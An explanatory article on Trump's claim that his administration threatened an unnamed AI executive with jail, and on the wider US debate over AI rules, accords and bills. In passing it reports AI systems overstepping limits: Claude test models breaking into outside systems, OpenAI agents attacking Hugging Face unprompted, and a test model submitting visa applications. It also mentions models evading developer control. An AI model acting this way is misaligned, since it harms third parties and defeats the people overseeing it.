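# Trump's claim that his administration threatened to jail an AI executive (November 2026)

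## What Trump said on 60 Minutes and what he left out

In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, 2026, US President Donald Trump said that his administration had told the leader of a large artificial intelligence company to get ready for jail, and that the person then changed course. He would not name the person and did not say what they had done. He offered the story as an example of how the government can deal with the dangers of AI. The next day, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) described the warning and the change in behavior as unverified.

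Ross Douthat, a new correspondent on *60 Minutes*, CBS's Sunday-evening news magazine, conducted the interview. CBS taped it three days after the midterm elections of November 3, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). CBS News' *Sunday* (2026), a preview of the program, described it as Trump's first sit-down interview since the vote. Republicans had just lost both chambers of Congress, losing more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). An hour after the interview, Trump announced that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, would leave. AI was one of many subjects in the interview, alongside the Iran war, immigration and allegations of corruption. Most reports on the jail story followed on November 9.

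### The exchange about AI

EconoTimes reported that Trump told the story while arguing that the Justice Department could manage the risks of AI. *Trump Says He Told an AI Executive to Kiss His Family Goodbye* (Yildirim, 2026), an article for the technology site Gizmodo, also treats it as his example of why people can trust government agencies with the problem. Neither article quotes the question Douthat had asked. *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head of a Top* (Wilkins, 2026), in Futurism, calls the story a "bizarre left-turn in the conversation". It would seem less abrupt if Trump and Douthat had already been discussing who should police AI companies.

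Trump said that "somebody was reported to us to be doing something bad with AI." Wilkins quotes him describing the alleged warning that followed: "We called them very strongly and said, get ready to go to jail." Trump added that the person should also give his wife a kiss goodnight.

*特朗普自曝警告某AI巨头CEO*, a Chinese translation by the Sina blogger 穗城流年 (2026), gives the clearest account of what happened next because it sets out the exchange speaker by speaker. In it, Douthat interrupts to ask who the person was, and Trump answers that he cannot say. Trump then repeats the warning in more detail, saying officials had asked the person, "Do you like the color orange?", an allusion to prison uniforms. They told him to go home at once, see his wife and children and kiss them good night, "because tomorrow morning you are going to jail."

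Trump gave two wordings of the same warning within a few sentences. The first mentions a wife but no children, and only the second includes the question about orange. Neither can serve as a record of what an official said. In both versions, nobody tells the person what to stop doing or that stopping would keep him out of jail. The listener has to infer this from how Trump's account ends.

Trump's anecdote ends with the person having "totally changed everything." Yildirim attributes those words to Trump, and EconoTimes also has Trump saying that the person changed. In 穗城流年's translation, however, Douthat says something like "let me guess" and supplies the outcome himself, and Trump tells him he is exactly right. A translator can easily mix up two speakers in a fast exchange, but the line does make sense as an interviewer's guess at where the anecdote was heading. Trump adopted the claim either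 way, but if the translation has the speakers right, his own evidence that the threat worked is only his agreement with Douthat's guess.

Trump also didn't state the person's rank himself, saying only "somebody". Douthat introduced the idea of a leader at a major AI company in a question, and Trump replied, "One of the big ones."

Trump also said he doubted the conduct was malicious. Yildirim reports that Trump believed the person had not acted "maliciously", while EconoTimes reports that he doubted there was malice but allowed that there might have been some. Partly excusing the person seems odd given the rest of the story, in which the government told him he would be in jail by morning.

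### Two versions from CBS

CBS published two transcripts of the interview on the same evening. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) covers the edited program, which opens with narration about the Republicans' "extraordinary midterm repudiation". CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump* (2026) begins with Douthat thanking the president and asking for his "political analysis" of the defeat, and it keeps the false starts and half-finished words. The network also posted a 51-minute video.

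The progressive commentator David Pakman estimated that CBS cut about half of the recorded interview, according to Raw Story's *Uncut footage exposes Trump’s ‘rigged’ rambling scrubbed by Bari Weiss’ network* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ Edited Trump the Way He Sued Them for Editing Harris*, compared the program with the long video and found that CBS had removed much of what Molloy considered Trump's wildest talk. Molloy did not think this was a scandal, given the length of a television slot, but did see a double standard, because Trump had sued over the editing of a 2024 interview with Kamala Harris.

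The edited broadcast still covered AI. CBS's summary lists it among the topics, and Yildirim describes the jail remarks as part of Sunday's broadcast. The existence of two versions may help explain why the press quotations differ slightly. Yildirim's article links to one YouTube video of the interview and Wilkins's to another. Yildirim quotes the orange question but omits "get ready to go to jail", which Wilkins quotes. Yildirim also runs the opening sentence about the tip straight into the orange question, whereas in 穗城流年's translation a first warning, Douthat's question and Trump's refusal come between them. A reporter shortening the passage would produce the same mismatch, so it isn't evidence that CBS altered the passage. But someone who read only Gizmodo would not learn that Trump recounted the warning twice.

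### The missing facts

The only fact Trump openly refused to give was the person's name. He did not supply the others, and in the exchange as 穗城流年 translated it, Douthat asked only who the person was, not what the person did or which law that broke.

| Point | What Trump said or accepted | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A leader at a major AI company, with a wife and children | Name and job title |
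| Company | "One of the big ones" | Which one |
| Conduct | "Something bad with AI", perhaps without malice | The act, and whom it harmed or endangered |
| Tip | Somebody reported the person "to us" | Who made the report, and to which office |
| Caller | "We" | Which official or agency, and whether Trump took part |
| Date | Nothing | When the tip, the warning and the change took place |
| Law | Jail "tomorrow morning" | The offense, and any statute behind it |
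| Investigation | Nothing | Whether agents or prosecutors ever opened a case |
| Change | The person "totally changed everything" | What changed, and how the government knew |

Trump's failure to say what the executive did matters more than his failure to give a name, though the name has drawn the most curiosity and reporters immediately began ruling people in and out based on their family lives. "Something bad with AI" could equally describe an executive who used a chatbot to defraud investors or one whose company was about to release a dangerous model. Only the second case has much to do with the AI safety debate in which Trump used the story. Without knowing what the executive did, it is also impossible to tell whether the change was a large or small concession, or whether jail was ever a realistic prospect.

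The date is also hard to determine. Yildirim points to a September 14 post on Truth Social, Trump's social network, in which Trump claimed that his administration had already stopped people in AI from doing bad or potentially bad things. If Trump meant the same incident, the alleged warning came before mid-September. Yildirim considers the connection unclear, and the quoted interview doesn't settle it.

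EconoTimes noted that the interview identified no investigation or enforcement outcome. On November 5, the day before CBS taped the interview, the Justice Department had announced a new unit for AI-related enforcement, the Super Intelligence (SI) Task Force, but the announcement did not link it to Trump's story. "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence of every kind since autumn 2026, whereas researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that would exceed human ability across the board. The department also used the term for more ordinary technology in an indictment announced the same day as the task force. The indictment accuses three foreign nationals of using "SI" to pose as company executives and lawyers in a fraud in which businesses allegedly lost over $129 million. The department did not connect that case to Trump's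 account either. Wilkins noticed that Trump himself still said "AI" in the interview.

### Who "we" were

In the English quotations, Trump never says "I" when he describes the warning. He says that somebody was reported "to us", that "we called" and that "we said". He did not specify whether he meant himself, his staff, the Justice Department or the government at large, but several headline writers chose one of these meanings.

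In Gizmodo's headline, Trump personally tells the executive to kiss his family goodbye, and in the line beneath it he asks about the color orange. The page's search-engine title attributes the threat to "His Administration", which is closer to his words. Futurism's headline says Trump "Secretly Threatened to Arrest" the head of an AI lab, but in the remarks Wilkins quotes, Trump spoke of jail and mentioned neither arrest nor secrecy. Wilkins's article also says the White House "almost moved to arrest" the executive, which implies that officials nearly went beyond a verbal threat. Wilkins describes the trouble as a matter of "AI safety", which is narrower than "something bad with AI".

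In its headline, IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026) has Trump asking about orange and "His Team" warning the executive to prepare for jail. The quotations don't support that split, since Trump used "we" for both lines. The subheading is more careful, noting that Trump gave no name, specific allegation or evidence.

Some retellings also made the executive's title more specific. 穗城流年 calls the person the CEO of an AI giant in a headline, and Yildirim writes "the CEO" when reporting the doubt about malice. Trump had agreed only that the person was a leader at a big company. That could mean the chief executive, but an interviewer might call many people at a large AI company leaders, so anyone using "CEO" to identify the person is relying on a detail Trump did not give.

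The Justice Department's role is harder to judge. 穗城流年's translation opens with Trump saying that the department had once handled such a case. The English quotation of the same sentence starts with "We had a situation" and does not mention the department. EconoTimes reports that Trump was arguing at the time that the department could manage AI risks, so he probably named it just before he began the anecdote, and the translator then merged the two sentences. If so, Trump implied that the department had dealt with the matter, which would make the warning an act of law enforcement, but he did not say that anyone from the department made the call.

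## Trump's case that existing law and a strong president are enough

Since September, Trump had argued that the United States can handle the dangers of AI without strict new rules for the companies that build it, and he used the jail story to support that position. He made different parts of this argument in his posts, his remarks to reporters and the *60 Minutes* interview. He thinks the risks are real but exaggerated, and he fears that strict rules could let China overtake the United States. In his view, criminal and civil law already covers executives who do wrong, and a determined president can use that law faster than a regulator could.

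Trump made the first two points directly in the interview. He said he didn't mind guardrails, meaning rules or safeguards that limit AI companies and their systems, but he didn't want "to put us in a deep second position" behind China, as Yildirim quotes him. He called the risk "not nearly as real as they talked" and said it "can be managed." He was also willing to work with the Democrats on AI safety. This is milder than his position in September, when, by Yildirim's account, he treated the alarm about AI as a hoax.

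The jail story illustrates the rest of the argument. Trump says a single call threatening jail by morning changed an executive's behavior. That took no new statute, and no regulator works that fast. A federal agency normally has to publish a draft of a new rule, take public comments and then defend the final version in court, which can take years.

### The posts of September 14

Trump put this view in writing on Monday, September 14, 2026, during a public alarm that had started in the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said that employees there "earnestly" believed AI could kill all of humanity within the next decade. Hubinger's own estimate of the risk was above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in an essay that the pace of development was unsafe, and he urged the industry to slow down while governments helped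 establish stronger safeguards. According to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that AI was quickly becoming more powerful, potentially beyond what people can understand and monitor.

Trump replied on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one "in spades". He added: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He was therefore claiming that the government already has the powers it needs and only has to use them, not that AI companies should operate outside the law or that regulators have no role.

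In the same post, Trump claimed to have stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad," things. He gave Amodei as his example and said Amodei was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Trump did not explain what Amodei had done, and the White House did not immediately answer Scribner's request for comment. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic in public. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the government had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump may have had one of those disputes in mind. If so, the September claim is about official pressure on a company, which is quite different from a phone call telling one person to kiss his wife goodnight.

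In the posts, Trump also threatened critics of AI. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) also quotes his warning that he could pursue "BAD" actors through "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System." That could be an answer to people who want new AI laws, but Hampton places it among attacks on AI's opponents, so it isn't certain that Trump meant executives. Two days after the September 14 posts, the Justice Department issued a public reminder that anyone acting for a foreign power must register or risk up to five years in prison. The notice did not mention AI or data centers, and it affirmed the right to free speech.

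### The race with China

"WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote on September 14, adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. He had told reporters much the same the day before. An American safety law binds American companies but not Chinese ones. If the country with the best AI gains a decisive advantage, even a modest delay could put the United States at a serious and perhaps permanent disadvantage. Someone who accepts that and also thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated has good reason to oppose strict rules.

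Many of Trump's opponents accept part of this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that after meeting Trump on September 29, Amodei said everyone had to work together to "win safely". The two sides disagree mostly about how much a given rule would slow American companies and how much danger it would remove. Trump offered no estimate of either. Requiring labs to report serious incidents within a few days would presumably delay them far less than banning them from training larger models, yet the argument about China applies to both rules in the same way.

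David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, gave a different reply to the executives who wanted a slowdown, arguing that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI themselves, without a regulatory framework. This is partly right, since they run their companies. But a lab that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors, just as Trump fears the United States would if it slowed down alone. Accepting that worry for countries while dismissing it for companies would be inconsistent.

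Trump's suggestion that China welcomes American opposition to AI is also doubtful. On the day of his posts, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, criticized calls to slow AI development and complained of "fear-mongering". His statement may not reflect what the Chinese government wants, but publicly Beijing was taking Trump's side against Amodei.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

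The best evidence for Trump's claim about existing law is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation he didn't mention. The FTC, which enforces much of federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The investigation had begun that summer and concerned possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

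Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The commission didn't need an AI law to do this because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Existing law can therefore put pressure on a leading AI company, and can apply to safety questions that its drafters never considered.

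The investigation is weaker support for Trump's other points. The FTC enforces civil law and cannot jail anyone, and its subpoenas and requests for testimony show only that it is investigating, not that a company has broken the law. It is also a regulator, and a fairly slow one, which was still gathering evidence months after the investigation began. When Trump told reporters on September 29 that the government would "nab" people who misused AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

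Private lawsuits may also hold AI companies liable for harm. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI violated a computer-fraud statute and that the AI's autonomy is no defense. If they win, Trump will have a good example of an old law covering a new kind of harm. The question is still open, and Anthropic warned prospective investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

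### The White House accord

For everyday safety work, Trump relies on the companies. On September 29, he and the leaders of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, but their companies did not sign.

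*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea was Zuckerberg's and came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat beside him at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang gathered support. Going from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week is very fast, and was possible partly because one of the companies wrote the terms. This sequence of events is better documented than anything in the jail story.

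The text takes up one page, and companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, agree to establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
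2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same kind of check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

These commitments are substantial on paper. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The hacking clause addresses a problem that had already occurred. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

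The accord is not legally enforceable, however. Congress passed no statute and no agency issued a rule, so the companies have no new legal duties, and the text sets no penalties or timeline. If a signatory never hired an outside auditor, no official could fine it for breaking the accord. The FTC does sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the terms. It would bring that case under consumer protection law and would have to show that the promise misled people.

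Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* also quotes him comparing it to a constitution and saying "I signed it as president". His signature gives the accord political weight, since a company that broke its word would embarrass a president who has shown he will go after companies that anger him. For Trump, the risk of angering him may be the real enforcement mechanism, as it is in the jail story.

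His officials defended the approach in gentler terms. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI. This is probably the administration's best argument against detailed legislation, because a law written around today's models could be out of date before its first enforcement case. Trump added that the models are so complex that it is hard for anyone to come in and examine them, but the accord asks outside auditors to do much the same thing.

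The signatories disagreed about what the accord had settled. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Zuckerberg also called it a start. The accord, which Trump signed, states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, although he says the country doesn't need that kind of legislation.

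### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Trump said its purpose is to keep the United States in the lead while protecting Americans' interests, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Force is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael.

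The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, biological threats and other dangerous uses of civilian technology, and problems with keeping models under control and holding someone accountable for them. By the White House's account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

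The same week, its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

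This is the closest public parallel to the alleged warning in Trump's story. In both, officials demand that companies correct their behavior and rely on the government's general power over them to back the demand. The Force, however, issued its demand openly and to every company. By setting up a reporting system, the administration has also conceded that a president can phone an executive only about misconduct he has heard of. In the jail story, he heard because somebody came forward. If the labs were already reporting dangerous incidents to the government promptly, the Force would have had little reason to threaten them over delays.

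Trump's confidence about the risk is also less convincing because he gave the interview three weeks after the Force had agreed to ask his science advisers how serious the dangers were.

### How much the jail story can prove

Nobody has verified Trump's story, and even if it is entirely true, it is only one case, which he chose. To judge whether such warnings work, we would need to know how many executives the government warned, how many changed course, how many ignored the warning or hid what they were doing, and what they would have done without a warning. An executive who learned that someone had reported him might have stopped anyway, on his lawyers' advice.

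It also sounds like an easy case. Trump doubted that the person had acted maliciously, and someone who causes trouble by mistake will probably stop when the government calls, even without a threat of prison. An executive who thought the conduct was legal and had the money to fight in court would be harder to persuade. A warning can only work on such a person if prosecutors could plausibly carry it out, so the story depends on existing criminal law being as broad as Trump says.

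Some of the dangers that worried people in September don't involve a guilty executive. When Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, no one at Anthropic had to order it, and a call to Amodei the night before would not have prevented the break-ins unless he knew they were about to happen. Monitoring, audits and containment are better suited to such failures. The accord calls for the first two, so it is a more relevant answer to the AI safety debate than Trump's anecdote.

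A system of warnings would also cause some of the harm that Trump attributes to rules. If the executive really "totally changed everything" overnight, his company presumably lost time and work, which would have helped Chinese competitors as much as a regulatory delay would. Trump could reply that a warning burdens only one company instead of all of them, which is a fair point if officials pick the right company. But relying on warnings also makes the protection depend on the judgment of whoever is president, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

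## The case for written AI rules instead of private warnings

People who want AI legislation can agree with Trump that the government sometimes has to stop an AI company quickly, but they don't want officials to rely on private phone calls. A published rule tells companies in advance what they may not do, and it applies to all of them. Officials who enforce it leave a record, and the company can appeal.

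An executive at a rival company who watched *60 Minutes* would have learned that somebody did "something bad with AI" and nearly went to jail, but she could not have checked whether her own company was doing the same thing. If the conduct was dangerous, it could have continued at other labs after the alleged warning ended it at one. Without a record, Congress can't find out whether officials treat companies alike, and the next administration can't learn from the case. An executive who thinks the officials misread the tip has no formal decision to appeal.

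No prominent politician or safety advocate appears to have made this argument about the *60 Minutes* story. Yildirim, for example, quotes no critic of the warning. Supporters of AI legislation had made their case earlier and about AI in general.

### Who wants written rules

The best-known call for government action came in September from Amodei (2026), the head of an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems now help build their successors. He also cited an unprompted attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

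Amodei blamed part of the danger on "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and each step of his plan needs governments at some point:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, but Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
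3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

If every company is racing because the others are, threatening one executive leaves the race in place. Amodei's essay mainly supports the claim that rules should apply to everyone, since he was not writing about fair procedure. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, and to pace frontier AI development more generally.

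Some who want regulation don't trust Amodei to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Karpf and Trump therefore agree that companies need something to fear, but Karpf wants that fear to come from regulators.

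The main AI safety bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Democrat Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards and warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

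Both men were speaking months before the midterms. The Democrats will control Congress from January, and Yildirim reports that voters elected candidates, mostly Democrats, who promised tighter limits on the industry's expansion. Those promises were largely about data centers, so they don't show how the new members would vote on dangerous models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, so the bill has some support in both parties. But it was still in committee in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

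### What would happen after a tip

The FRONTIER Act, the California law SB 53, and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would each handle a tip like the one in Trump's story differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A new Commerce Department office, and licensed outside organizations at the largest companies | Outside evaluators and the Commerce Department | The state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law |
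| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk, if it wants to block a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size | That the company broke a duty to publish, to report or to follow its own safety framework |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, with a later appeal to a federal court | A federal court | A state court |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day for breaking reporting rules, and up to $10 million a day or 10 years in prison for defying an order | A court order against the model; Hashim describes no fine or prison term | Up to $1 million per violation, with no prison term |

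#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Such an incident involves stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. An executive's use of a chatbot to defraud investors would not qualify. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from companies but not from the public, so the kind of tip that led to a jail threat in Trump's story might be ignored.

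The company itself would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. At the largest companies, the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment by a licensed outside organization.

The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

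An emergency order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if there is no time. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

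The right to appeal would be limited. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional questions. A company might therefore have to withhold a model for about six weeks before a judge considered the case. But it would have the accusation and the conditions for lifting the order in writing. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders with sensitive details removed.

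The bill would also allow jail, but only for a person who willfully violates an emergency order or gets someone else to do so. By then, the company would know exactly what it had to stop, whereas in Trump's account the threat of jail came first.

One clause would make emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which federal officials, "including the President", may act to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers "any action" with that purpose or effect, and a company could sue over a violation. A threatening call like the one Trump described could well fall under the clause if it was meant to stop the release of a dangerous model, but a real criminal investigation into fraud would not. The clause would do little for an executive who complied quietly, as Trump says this one did, because he would probably never sue.

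#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, a confidential document that Politico published on October 16, would make it harder for officials to block a model. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The department could block a model only if the danger came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

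Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

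For a company, this is close to the ideal alternative to a midnight threat, because an independent judge hears the case before anything happens. It is less attractive to someone worried about a model that could cause a disaster within days. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

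Hashim saw the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. If that is right, unpredictable pressure has a drawback missing from Trump's story. A company that expects arbitrary treatment from officials will ask Congress to limit their powers, including powers the government might need in an emergency.

#### California's law

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. As enacted in 2025, it requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which would matter if the tip in Trump's story came from inside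 the company.

SB 53 gives officials no power to block a model, and only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The law counts a developer as large once its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company that size could easily pay. The law's effect will depend more on whether incidents become public and how much companies fear the publicity than on the fines.

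### Whether threats change corporate behavior

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and concluded that there is much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. The most important part of certainty is the chance of being caught. There is little evidence that making long prison sentences even longer deters many people.

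In a study that Nagin discusses, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary compared offending in Florida just before and just after people turned 18, when they become subject to much harsher adult penalties. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday, and they could rule out a drop of 11% or more. Turning 18 did not make people easier to catch, so the comparison came close to isolating the effect of harsher penalties.

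Trump's story could still be true under this theory. The caller had apparently already identified the executive, whose chance of getting caught was therefore close to 100%. The executive may have changed course because the government knew what he was doing, and the talk of orange clothing may have added little. Other executives learned only that the government sometimes finds out. Regular outside audits and a duty to report incidents would raise the chance of detection across the industry, which Nagin's review suggests should matter most.

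The best evidence for Trump's approach comes from a Hawaiian probation program called HOPE. A judge warned people on probation that every violation would bring a short jail stay, and the court acted quickly when violations occurred. In a randomized trial, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that 21% of participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, against 47% of a comparison group. This suggests a clear warning of immediate jail can work. But the court told participants exactly which rules applied and punished violations consistently, so HOPE resembles a published rule at least as much as a private call. When Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested similar programs on about 1,500 people in four other states, they found no overall reduction in arrests.

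Most of this research concerns street crime and probation. An executive has more money and reputation to lose, and may fear even a short jail term more than most people do. He also shares decisions with colleagues, lawyers and a board, so frightening him may not change what the company does.

In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of corporate crime deterrence and combined their results in a meta-analysis. They compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Single measures generally had little effect. Mixtures worked best, and the reviewers thought that consistent inspections with some cooperation or education could make a substantial difference. The studies covered very different offenses and many were not experiments, so the findings are at best a rough guide to AI companies.

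This suggests that one frightening call can't govern an industry. A law from Congress that relied only on large fines might not either, since it would also be a single measure. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a mixture because it combines reporting, outside assessments, chances to correct problems, and penalties. Anthropic's draft also includes outside evaluators, but without licensing they may not find much. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

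### Slow, captured or out of date

Trump's supporters can fairly object that written rules arrive late. In September, the industry's warnings met "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Amodei had made the same complaint in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

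Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, outside assessments would not begin for roughly a year and a half, or longer, if everyone used the full time allowed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and the largest companies would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire one. Regular assessments could easily come too late for full recursive self-improvement, which, according to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recently said might arrive in 2027.

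California's requirements could end before the federal ones begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would override closely related state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The text sets no later start date for the override, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks.

The emergency powers would not have the same delay, because the bill sets no waiting period for them and the Secretary could issue a provisional order without advance notice. Getting a law through Congress is slow, but once it has passed, a written order can be almost as fast as a phone call.

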